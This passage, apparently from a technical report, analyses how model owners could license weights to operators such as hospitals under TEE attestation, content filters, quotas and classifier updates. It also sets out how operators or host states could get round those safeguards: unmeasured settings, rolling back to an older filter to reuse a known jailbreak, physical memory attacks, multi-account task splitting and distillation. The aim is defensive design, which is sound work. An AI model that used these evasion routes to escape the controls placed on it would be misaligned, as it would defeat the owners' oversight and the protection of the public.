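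Expiry dates are the hardest limits to enforce. A TPM has a clock, but Bettinger and colleagues cite work in which an attacker misconfigured a TPM's clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. A one-year licence that relied on a clock running that slow could last about 540 days. The model's owner can instead license a total number of tokens, such as 365 million, and send refills on physical media. The program would record each refill's serial number along with the total, so that the operator can't load the same refill twice.

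Without a further limit, a server producing 500 tokens a second could use up that year's allowance in eight and a half days. The program can prevent this with an hourly cap measured by the processor's tick counter, which doesn't require the date. After every restart, the program should treat the current hour's tokens as already used, or the administrator could get a new hour's allowance by rebooting.

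## What prototype experiments have measured

Researchers have tested the main parts of the hospital's arrangement separately: a content filter inside a TEE, a safety benchmark tied to one set of weights, and the speed of large models on protected GPUs.

### A content filter in an Amazon enclave

Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use tools and chat with people online. They ran the agent with a wrapper program in an AWS Nitro Enclave and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. When the enclave starts, a script isolates it from the network and launches a small local server, which applies the filter and is the agent's only route to a language model.

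The researchers then acted as a dishonest developer, changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed attestation 100 times, and the answer shown to the user 100 times. Verification caught all 210 changes. The trials confirm that the software makes the comparisons it should, but they cover only changes that hashes and signatures are designed to expose. They don't measure how well the enclave would resist an operator trying to break into it.

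The team also compared the system's speed with that of an ordinary deployment outside a TEE. They ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of chat messages, some of them toxic, and ran Loki, a tool that checks claims by searching the web, on a set of factual questions.

| Task | In the enclave | Outside a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
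| Answering a ToxicChat message | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Answering a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely. The enclave took 2.8 seconds on average to answer ToxicChat messages, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds.

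These delays are little guide to how a licensed model would perform, because the agent's language model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside servers and no part of the experiment used a GPU TEE. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the proxies that carry messages in and out of the enclave. A hospital server that held both the model and the filter would relay far fewer messages, but it would have to run both models inside protected hardware.

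The enclave machine also cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the whole guardrail program and its operating system have to stay in memory. Over a year, that is about $1,700 instead of $90, which is small compared with the price of a GPU server.

Jin and colleagues' system was also built for a different situation from licensing. An agent's developer has to convince users, whereas in licensing an operator has to convince the model's owner. Those users can request a new attestation for every answer, but a model owner needs one only when the software asks for the key or renews its lease. If an attestation took the same 98 milliseconds on the hospital's hardware, renewing a five-minute lease would take 28 seconds a day. The experiment also relied on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, to measure the program correctly. That assumption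 suits a partner cloud better than a hospital running its own server.

### Forty-six unsafe messages in a hundred

Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe messages, so about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would pass the filter. Every attestation would still verify, because it confirms only that the approved filter ran, regardless of how many unsafe messages the filter missed.

The filter also blocked 11% of the safe messages in the test. Its precision was 0.59, so it flagged about 38 safe messages for every 54 unsafe ones it caught. If a hospital sent 10,000 requests a day and 10 were unsafe, a filter with these error rates would catch about five of the unsafe requests and block around 1,100 legitimate ones.

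A single overall score can hide a filter's high miss rate. The figures imply about 340 safe messages for every 100 unsafe ones. Weighting the filter's scores for the two groups by size gives an average of about 0.81 out of 1, which looks respectable even though the filter misses nearly half of the unsafe messages. An owner choosing a classifier should ask for its recall on the forbidden subject and its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

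The 46 missed messages could produce fewer than 46 harmful answers, since the model's own training might lead it to refuse some of them. ToxicChat tests for toxic language, so its results are also weak evidence of how well a filter would catch toxin recipes. Anthropic's classifiers, which covered a narrow subject, stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in one test. An owner can't use attestation to find out which of these results its own filter resembles.

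### A safety benchmark tied to the weights

An owner could instead measure a model's safety in advance and attach the result to the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does this when neither side trusts the other. The model provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the provider can't prepare the model for them. The protocol has three steps:

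1. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the test, a TEE first compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. The provider and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the model and the test.
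3. A TEE that serves users loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, it returns a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a Nitro Enclave with four processor cores and no GPU. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each and sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

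| Measure | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave was 10% slower than the same four cores without an enclave, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because Amazon requires a larger machine to host it. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for ordinary processors, while the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

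At these speeds, the prototype could run an occasional audit but not a service. Generating the longest permitted answer to each of the 500 toxicity prompts would take about 19 hours and cost about $7. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times.

### From one test to a running service

The protocol prevents a provider from testing a well-behaved model and serving a different one, as long as users check the signed statements. Whether the test results apply to the service depends on what the test covered and how much has changed since.

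The toxicity score is only an estimate, even for identical weights. In the enclave, 12 of the 500 answers were toxic, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 4.1% for the true rate on similar prompts. The same compressed model scored 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three machines, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to randomness in how a language model picks its words. If a licence required a rate below 2%, the model would pass on one machine and fail on the other two.

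Compression adds a further gap because the protocol lets a provider audit a compressed model and present it as an approximation of the full model it deploys. The two versions had similar toxicity rates, but their general-knowledge scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. For a safety condition, it's better to test the exact version that will run.

A licensed service also includes a classifier, a threshold and the instructions given to the model, all of which affect its answers. The owner could audit the complete serving image and tie the score to that image's measurement. Changing the threshold would then correctly break the link to the score.

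However, a toxicity rate of 2.4% on typical prompts from one collection doesn't show whether someone who keeps trying for a month will find a prompt that works. The signed score also stays the same when people discover new jailbreaks after the audit. A one-time benchmark is therefore useful for comparing versions before approving one, but it is weak evidence of how a service will behave a year later.

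*AttestLLM* takes a different approach by checking a model repeatedly while it runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, designed it for consumer devices whose TEEs have only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model. The model runs outside the TEE, and its maker hides a watermark, a secret pattern, in the output of each layer. Every 50 to 500 tokens, the TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers and checks their watermarks. If an attacker has altered t of a model's M layers and the TEE checks k of them in each of r rounds, the chance of escaping detection is

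P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. For example, an attacker who altered one layer out of 32 would escape a check of four layers 87.5% of the time. After 20 checks, the chance falls to about 7%. At one check every 50 tokens, that takes 1,000 tokens.

The method relies on the device's operating system being trustworthy, which an owner can't assume on a server run by the hospital's administrator. The watermark also shows only which weights are running, not whether their answers are safe. But an owner could borrow the idea of repeated checks by having the serving program rerun its startup test of the filter at each lease renewal, using secret prompts, and discard the key if the filter let them through. This would catch a filter that had crashed or loaded the wrong settings, but not one vulnerable to a new jailbreak.

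### How much a GPU TEE slows a model

Academic tests found that confidential computing slows language models modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, compared models running on NVIDIA's H100 GPU with and without its confidential-computing mode. The mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once and longer prompts. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

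Mozilla staff measured a larger loss on a rented H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion. Those gaps are percentages of the slower, confidential throughput, so the losses relative to ordinary throughput are 15.0% and 17.5%. The average wait for the first token was also 22 to 28% longer. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

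*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from Phala, a cloud company that sells confidential computing, found that a B300 GPU in confidential mode does matrix arithmetic at 99.8% of its ordinary speed. Throughput when serving a language model still fell by 13 to 27%, because data moving between the processor and the GPU has to pass through an encrypted channel. Serving software normally sends many small pieces of data at once, but in confidential mode they have to queue.

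Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss, and a short patch recovered up to 92% at high load. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence for the cause of the loss than for its exact size. The slow channel also slows restarts. Loading the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with a redesigned one.

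*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai, found that each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one common serving program, producing the next token for a group of requests took about 185 instructions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. One B200 GPU lost 34 to 39% of its throughput with standard software, but under 1% with patched software.

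NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, advertises 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on load, with software that includes similar patches.

| Who measured | GPU | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, a university | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mozilla | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
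| Yin and Wang, a vendor | B300 | 13–27%, before changes to the software |
| Asad and Grunseid, a vendor | B200 | 34–39% with standard software, about 1–3% when tuned |
| NVIDIA, the manufacturer | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The lowest figures in the table come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results, but their explanation fits the other measurements. The GPU itself hardly slows down, so much of the difference depends on the serving software. An operator who installs a standard version could lose a third of the machine's capacity.

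### The joint cost of a TEE and a classifier

These experiments measured TEEs and classifiers separately, so their joint cost has to be an estimate. Suppose a classifier needs a share c of the model's own computation, and confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction t. To serve the same traffic, the operator then needs

(1 + c) / (1 − t)

times as much hardware as for the model alone in ordinary mode. The table uses about 1% for Anthropic's newest classifiers and 23.7% for its 2025 system.

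| Loss from the TEE | Hardware needed with a 1% classifier | Hardware needed with a 23.7% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (tuned software) | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| 17.5% (Mozilla's larger model) | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 39% (standard software, worst case) | 1.66 | 2.03 |

Both protections together add about 4% to the hardware bill with a modern classifier and tuned software, but double it with an older classifier and standard software.

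The formula assumes that the TEE slows the classifier and the model equally. It may slow the classifier more, because the classifier reads a lot of text and writes almost nothing. Asad and Grunseid ran a large model across eight GPUs with prompts of 1,024 tokens and measured a loss of 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14.4% for answers of 256. Most of the loss occurred while the model was reading the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data. If the classifier lost 14.4% and the model 3%, the 1.28 in the table would become 1.31. A small classifier can avoid this exchange between GPUs by running on one.

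The delay per request is also manageable. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters that takes about 57 milliseconds per decision. Mozilla's staff found two average increases in first-token time under confidential mode at fixed request rates, the larger of which was 28%. If the classifier slowed by that much, each decision would take about 73 milliseconds, and checking both the prompt and the finished answer would add about 0.15 seconds.

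The classifier also needs GPU memory. With 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up 16 gigabytes, about 9% of the usable memory on a B200. If the classifier doesn't fit beside the model, the hospital needs another GPU. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested a guard model on a second GPU using a much slower technology, computation on encrypted data. The guard model added no delay because it finished its check before the main model had finished a 200-token answer.

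Throughput may hardly matter to the hospital. A server that produces 500 tokens a second can generate a daily allowance of a million tokens in 33 minutes, or 67 minutes if the protections halve its speed. A partner cloud that keeps its GPUs busy all day would have to buy more hardware to make up for the lost speed. The hospital would have difficulty at busy times, such as the start of a shift. In Mozilla's tests, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in ordinary mode. Requests beyond that point only lengthened the queue.

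## How an operator could remove or avoid required safeguards, and what prevents it

Even a filter that barely slows the hospital's server will block some questions that staff want answered, so someone may try to get around it. An insider at the hospital, the model owner or a supplier could do so without their employer's approval, or the operator could do so as a matter of policy. The host state, meaning the government of the country where the machines are located, could also try, since it may run the machines itself or have the legal power to make the operator cooperate.

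Attestation stops the most direct attempt, which is to edit the approved software and then ask for the key. The table lists the remaining failures, except quota evasion through restarts and extra copies.

| Failure | Who could cause or exploit it | Would attestation reveal it? | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard left outside the attested boundary | Insider, operator, host state | No | Make the filter the only way to reach the model, inside the measured image |
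| Settings loaded but not measured | Insider, operator, host state | No | Measure every setting that affects the filter, and check all other input strictly |
| Approval policy too loose or too old | Insider, operator, host state | Only if the verifier also checks versions and dates | Short lists, minimum versions, approvals that expire |
| Compromised key broker or signing key | Insider at the owner or key service; an operator or state that runs the broker | No | Approval by two parties, keys in tamper-resistant hardware, an outside log |
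| Fault in the measured software | Anyone who can send requests; operator, host state | No | Small image, tests with hostile input, quick replacement |
| Loss of readable weights through a hardware or physical attack | Insider with access to the machine room, operator, host state | Usually not | Current firmware, secure premises, care over which model to license |
| Prompts or split tasks that pass a working filter | Any user; an operator or state with many accounts | No | Memory across sessions, a narrow list of permitted subjects, reports of blocked requests |
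| Answers used to train a substitute model | Insider, operator, host state | No | Quotas, text-only answers, contract terms |

NVIDIA acknowledges that its virtual-machine design does not protect against vulnerable inference code, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, or physical attacks.

### Filters and settings outside the measurements

Putting the filter inside the measured image rather than in the hospital's gateway closes the most obvious gap, but others can remain. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested Google's confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs and found that the GPU's signed report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver, the software in the virtual machine that loads this firmware. An altered driver could interfere with the encrypted channel that carries the weights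 to the GPU, so the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover the driver as well as the filter.

Staff who repair the server need some access to it. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require remote login and debugging attempts to fail, or to go through an emergency procedure that does not expose the model or its key. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a diagnostic service built into the measured image, which offers limited functions at a limited rate. A model owner could agree on a similarly limited set of commands with the hospital, so repairs do not require an ordinary administrator's login.

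Trail of Bits found that unmeasured settings were among the main problems in Meta's system. A file of environment variables loaded after the hardware had taken its measurements, so a malicious insider could have changed the program's behaviour without invalidating the attestation. Meta now accepts only certain characters in these variables and rejects variables known to be dangerous. The measurements also left out the host-supplied tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A new startup program checks these tables.

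Under Trail of Bits' rule, everything a TEE loads should be either measured or treated as hostile. For example, the hospital's name on the login page can be left unmeasured, but the program should check that it contains only ordinary text.

An owner who wants to change a threshold without rebuilding the whole image could log each security-critical file separately, as Meta does. Meta's logged files include the thresholds for its integrity checks and the instructions to its models. Cloudflare keeps the log, which holds only a hash of each file, and Meta keeps the models and instructions private. With such a log, the hospital could see that its filter had changed, but not whether the new version was stricter.

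### Approvals that outlive their purpose

The owner can also approve too much, for example by accepting every image it has ever signed. It can reduce this risk by making approvals expire. Meta's approvals last weeks for its virtual machines' base image and months for its models. For urgent cases, Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn files every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. A host that held back new lists could therefore keep a withdrawn program acceptable for about a day.

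In Meta's system, the user's phone makes these checks each time it connects. Under a licensing scheme, the key broker would make them only when it releases a key or renews a lease. With a new list every day and a one-hour lease, a withdrawn image could run for up to 25 hours. An air-gapped site can't get a new list every day, so the owner would have to accept a longer delay or let the model stop between deliveries.

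The verifier must also enforce a minimum version of the chip's firmware and check that version properly. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp relied on the version in the attestation report, which an attacker who had compromised old firmware could change to a newer one. An AMD chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and its firmware versions, and AMD issues a certificate for that key. Meta now reads the version from the certificate, which compromised firmware cannot forge.

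### Keys, verdicts and signatures

Attestation cannot expose a dishonest key administrator, who can ignore accurate evidence or change what counts as approved. A similar weakness arises when the broker relies on an outside verifier, such as Intel's service, which checks the hardware's evidence and returns a signed verdict. CENSUS advises the recipient to compare the verdict with the original evidence, since otherwise the recipient is trusting the service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service and described the bug as non-malicious.

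CENSUS also concluded that Intel could re-sign altered evidence, although it thinks this unlikely. Meta puts collusion with its hardware vendors outside its threat model. A model owner who relies on attestation also has to assume that the chip makers won't collude with the operator.

The key-release policy could also guard against theft of the owner's signing key by requiring an entry for each image in a log that neither the operator nor the signing staff control. A thief would then have to publish the rogue image's hash in the log, where the owner could notice an entry it had not made. Meta also builds its software in restricted systems that require more than one person to review changes.

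If the key to the weights leaks, the owner can encrypt the next version with a new key. NVIDIA's tests check that a retired key becomes unavailable under the policy. But anyone who already has the old key and the old encrypted file can decrypt that version at any time, on any computer, so the owner can also lose control of the weights if the broker is compromised.

The owner should also forbid the server from keeping its own copy of the key between restarts. CENSUS compares a key held by an outside broker with one that the virtual machine generates and seals for itself. The sealed key needs no network connection, but nobody outside can revoke it. The owner can disable a key held by an outside broker, and NVIDIA requires the service to then fail at its next startup.

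### Faults in the approved program

A measurement covers a program's bugs along with the rest of its code, so anyone who can type a prompt might be able to exploit a bug without changing the attestation. Trail of Bits thinks that negative testing, which checks how a system handles malicious input and misbehaving components, could have caught many of the 28 problems it found in Meta's system. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of them completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed, with a written justification for each.

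Meta also limits what a successful attacker could do. Its application runs in a container inside the virtual machine, and network traffic can enter and leave only through a few controlled paths. Its models load in a format that can contain only weights, so a model file cannot carry hidden code. The same restriction would help an owner who sends out new classifiers as signed files, because a faulty or stolen update could give the wrong scores but could not contain commands for the server to run.

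### Physical access and the chip makers' limits

Software cannot enforce safeguards on a readable copy of the weights, and physical access to the machine is a particular weakness because it can lead to such a copy. As SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports, researchers at two American universities showed that a person with this access could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research "does not change" the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to a separate report.

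AMD sometimes fixes problems outside its stated limits. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another flaw that requires physical access, for which AMD issued firmware updates as an additional defence. The updates for its standard server processors came out in November and December 2025, about eight months before the advisory, so an owner who required recent firmware would have had the protection before the flaw became public.

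Intel recommends an optional memory-integrity mode on its newer server processors as additional protection against some attacks that tamper with memory. Intel does not claim that the mode stops someone who only reads encrypted memory.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including devices that intercept traffic to the GPU or to main memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. However, it leaves the encryption of main memory to the processor makers, who treat physical attacks on it as out of scope. NVIDIA's reference design excludes all physical attacks, so the owner should not assume that the whole server meets the GPU paper's goal.

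The paper has one useful requirement for models that need several GPUs. The key-release policy can require Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt the traffic between them, unlike the older Hopper generation.

Hardware protection can also fail without physical access. A side channel is an indirect leak, such as a pattern in when a program reads memory, that lets an observer infer a secret. AMD's *TDXRay* treats the side channels in one recent study as known and out of scope, and refers developers to programming practices that avoid such patterns. These practices matter most for the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Even a slow leak could reveal the key, whereas copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights through the same leak would take far longer. The program can erase the key from memory after decrypting the weights.

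In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a different flaw, this one in AMD server processors, that could let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. For flaws like this, the owner has to stop releasing keys to affected processors until the maker supplies a fix, and then require the fixed version.

### Knowing where the processor is

Chip makers leave physical security to whoever holds the machine, so the owner of the weights needs to know who that is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that attestation does not identify the operator, so a remote user cannot use it to judge the risk of a physical attack. Meta's system originally had this gap. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, an attacker could have impersonated Meta's servers using a compromised AMD processor located anywhere. Meta now publishes a list of authorised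 machines.

Each machine with Intel's SGX has its own key for signing attestations, but a verifier cannot tell whether the genuine machine or a thief used it (Keysight, 2025). Intel suggests that platform owners identify their machines by certificate during attestation. Accepting only listed machines limits the damage from a stolen key. If the hospital's policy names four processors, a key stolen from any other processor cannot be used to obtain its model.

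The list works well if the owner trusts the company that runs the building, such as a large cloud provider. If the owner suspects the operator itself, the list only confirms that the operator has the weights.

### Physical custody by a host state

In a sovereign deployment, the machine stays in a state-controlled building for the whole licence term. Sceptics argue that this defeats the scheme, because a state that can extract the weights can stop using the filter whenever it chooses. The security writer Bruce Schneier raises the underlying objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), granting that the recent attacks require physical access but arguing that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

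Supporters can reply that an attacker still faces obstacles. Schneier quotes a description of the latest method as low-cost and not very complex, so the equipment may be cheap. But a hospital administrator who merely wants a looser threshold would still need unusual skills and time alone with the server, and would risk dismissal or prosecution. A state's intelligence service has skilled staff and faces no prosecutor at home, so these obstacles protect the owner much less against the state than against the hospital.

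Detection is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the October 2025 method outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone who copied the weights could use the copy in a closed building while the original server kept running with a valid attestation. The owner can add tamper-evident cabinets and independent inspections, and can give each customer slightly different weights so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. If a state refuses inspections, the owner can withhold the next version of the model.

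Revoking the key doesn't recover a copy that someone has already decrypted, but it cuts the state off from future models. If the owner releases a better model every six months, a state that loses its licence is two versions behind after a year. That could deter a state that wants a good assistant for its civil service over many years, but it would do little to deter one that wants help with a single weapons project, for which the old copy may be good enough.

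The reply is therefore strong for ordinary operators and for states that value a long relationship with the owner. With other states, the owner should assume it may lose the weights and license only a model it could accept losing. The owner could also insist that a company in another country host the model, but the state would then lose some of the independence it wanted.

### Requests that a working filter allows

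A user can evade safeguards without attacking the server by finding wording that the filter misses or by splitting a task across sessions. The operator can do this more easily than an ordinary user because it issues the accounts. It could give one person ten accounts, and a safeguard that links questions by account would treat that person as ten users.

Besides keeping a history across sessions and collecting a count of blocked requests, the owner could have the filter allow only clinical and administrative subjects instead of blocking a list of dangerous ones. Someone seeking a toxin would then have to disguise every question as hospital work, but the filter would also refuse more legitimate but unusual questions, such as one about the hospital's heating system.

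A further safeguard is to license a model that knows little about the forbidden subject, so that a request the filter misses gets a poor answer.

### Training a substitute on the answers

An operator can also avoid the safeguards through distillation, which means sending the licensed model many questions, recording its answers, and training a second model to give similar ones. The second model won't have the same weights and may be worse, but the operator can run it anywhere with no filter. The server's attestation stays valid throughout, because the approved software is answering questions as usual.

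A token quota slows an operator that is training a copy of the model on its answers, but may not prevent it. Suppose a hospital may generate a million tokens a day and an average answer is 500 tokens long. The hospital could then collect 2,000 answers a day, or 730,000 a year. A copy that only drafts discharge letters would need far fewer answers than one that imitates the whole model, so a quota strict enough to prevent the narrow copy would probably also prevent the hospital from using the model as its licence allows.

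The measured software can limit how much each answer reveals to someone training a copy of the model on recorded answers. Some model servers can return the probabilities of the words the model considered, which give more information than the text alone, so the owner can switch this feature off in the approved image. The filter also helps a little because the copy doesn't learn directly from blocked answers, though it may already have dangerous knowledge from earlier training.

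Distillation is hard to recognise from the requests, because a program that summarises 100,000 old patient records looks much like one that collects training examples. The difference is what the hospital does with the files afterwards. The owner can therefore forbid distillation in the contract and look for evidence later. For instance, it could make the model give distinctive, harmless answers to a few unusual questions, then ask a suspected copy the same questions. Rewriting the answers before training may remove these distinctive answers from the copy, and the owner can run the test only if it can send questions to the suspected model.

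## How classifiers are kept up to date away from the owner's servers

A toxin filter that works well on the day the hospital installs it will probably work less well six months later if it isn't updated, because people elsewhere find new wordings that get past it and share them. The owner may also forbid more subjects. Google's terms for its air-gapped cloud, for example, incorporate a prohibited-use policy that Google may update "from time to time", and a filter trained on last year's policy won't cover a subject that Google added this year.

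Model weights go out of date more slowly than classifiers. An old model still summarises a patient's notes as well as it did when the hospital licensed it. New jailbreaks also weaken the model's refusal training, but changing that training means producing and shipping new weights, which takes much longer than replacing a classifier.

An owner may have very little time to respond to a new jailbreak. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and two days later Amazon's chief executive told US officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline on 12 June, after an order from the US government. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the model returned with an extra layer of safeguards, which by Anthropic's account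 stops the technique about 99% of the time. Anthropic also conceded that making any model jailbreak-proof is "probably impossible", so the extra layer will presumably need replacing too.

Anthropic could change the safeguards once for everybody, but an owner with 30 licensed sites has to get the new filter onto servers that 30 other organisations run.

### Why a new filter stops the key

Suppose the hospital runs version 12 of the filter and the owner writes version 13 to block a new jailbreak. If the hospital installs version 13 while the key broker's list still contains only version 12's hash, the broker withholds the key, as it did when the administrator raised the threshold. The hospital then has no model until someone approves the new hash.

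Updates unrelated to the filter can cause the same refusal. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Update* tells operators of its confidential containers to change the stored reference values after upgrading the platform or changing the configuration of the program that runs on it, so that attestation succeeds again.

The safe order is to register the new hash, install the new version, and then remove the old hash. Between the first and last steps, the broker accepts both versions. This procedure doesn't force the hospital to install version 13, and if nobody removes the old hash, the broker will keep accepting version 12 indefinitely.

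### What NVIDIA's change-control tables require

NVIDIA lists nearly the same controls for each kind of update in two appendices titled *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, one for Kubernetes and one for virtual machines.

| Update | What it affects | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, host software or GPU driver | The hardware's evidence | Confirm that NVIDIA still supports the combination, and update reference values before releasing production keys |
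| Guest image or attestation program; on Kubernetes, also the inference server | Measurements of the guest | Record the new measurements, approve the policy change, keep the old values for rollback |
| Model file or its key; on Kubernetes, also the workload image | File hashes, key identity, release policy | Register the new file and retire old keys as the model's owner directs |
| Verifier, key broker or key service | How the system checks evidence and releases keys | Run tests that should succeed and tests that should fail, and check the audit records |
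| Emergency disablement | Stops key release | Keep an audit record and a recovery procedure |

Neither list mentions a content filter, so the rule that applies depends on where the owner put the filter. In the virtual-machine design, the filter is part of the guest image, and the operator should keep the old measurements. The same rule applies on Kubernetes if the filter is built into the inference server. If the filter runs in a separate container, the rule for workload images applies, which calls for retiring old keys and doesn't mention rollback. The owner should tell the operator which rule to follow rather than leave the operator to work it out from a table.

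A rollback here means returning to an earlier version of the software, and NVIDIA has a good reason to allow it. Version 13 might crash whenever 20 people use it at once, or block every question about morphine. If this happens at two in the morning, the hospital will want to restart version 12 and deal with the problem later. It can do that only if the broker still accepts version 12's hash.

But the broker can't distinguish between reasons for going back to an earlier version. An administrator who has read about the jailbreak that version 13 blocks can shut the server down, start version 12 and use the jailbreak. The attestation is valid, and the audit record looks the same as it would after a crash.

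The owner can let old hashes expire, as Meta's approvals do. The reference-value store in Confidential Containers records an expiry date for each value, and NVIDIA's list of failure modes requires the verifier to report an expired value as an error. A two-week grace period would give the hospital time to notice that version 13 crashes, but it would also leave the known hole open for two more weeks. For an update that closes a serious hole, the owner may prefer to allow no rollback.

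Versioning the filter separately from the server program removes part of this dilemma. If an update to the server program causes the crash, the hospital can go back to the old program and keep the new filter.

### Ways to retire an old filter

| Method | When the old filter stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the old reference value | When the server next asks for the key | A server that doesn't restart can run on for months |
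| Raise a minimum version number | When the server next asks for the key | The operator can't go back if the new version fails |
| Short lease | Within one lease of either change above | A network or broker failure longer than the lease stops the model |
| Separately signed filter file | When the server loads the new file | The operator can withhold the file |
| Delivery by hand | When someone installs the package | Weeks of delay, out of the owner's sight |

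These methods work best together. With a lease, the withdrawal of a hash takes effect at the next renewal instead of the hospital's next restart. But the broker will keep renewing the lease for an old filter until its hash is withdrawn or the minimum is raised.

A minimum version number saves the owner from having to find every old hash. Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* describes a command that stores a reference value as a whole number, so the owner's rule could be

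filter version ≥ 13

When the owner raises the minimum version number, the broker rejects every earlier version, including forgotten test versions. The version number has to be inside the signed filter file, or the administrator could relabel version 12 as 13. Anyone who can edit the reference values can also lower the minimum, so the owner needs control of that list. If version 13 turns out to be unusable, the owner can sign the old filter again as version 14 and accept the old filter's flaw for a few days. With a stored rollback value, the hospital's administrator would make that choice instead of the owner.

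If the filter is a separately signed file, the hospital can update it without restarting the server or losing the key, because the measurement covers only the rule for accepting a file. But if the owner writes the minimum version into the program, that minimum stays at 12 until the next full update, and the administrator can keep loading version 12 after newer filters are released. The broker can prevent this by sending the current minimum with every lease renewal.

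The owner should also have the program include the hash of the loaded filter file in its evidence, so that the owner can see at each renewal which filter each site is running. The key-release policy need not require any particular hash. Without the hash in the evidence, the owner would learn from a valid attestation only that the hospital had loaded some filter the owner had signed.

### Thirty days to install a release

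The owner can't remotely raise the minimum version at an air-gapped site. Somebody has to bring in each update, and the contract can set a deadline for doing so. Under Google's terms for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a customer that doesn't buy the Google-operated version must download and install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. Google normally gives a year's notice before it stops maintaining software, but it may force an upgrade sooner to address a material security risk.

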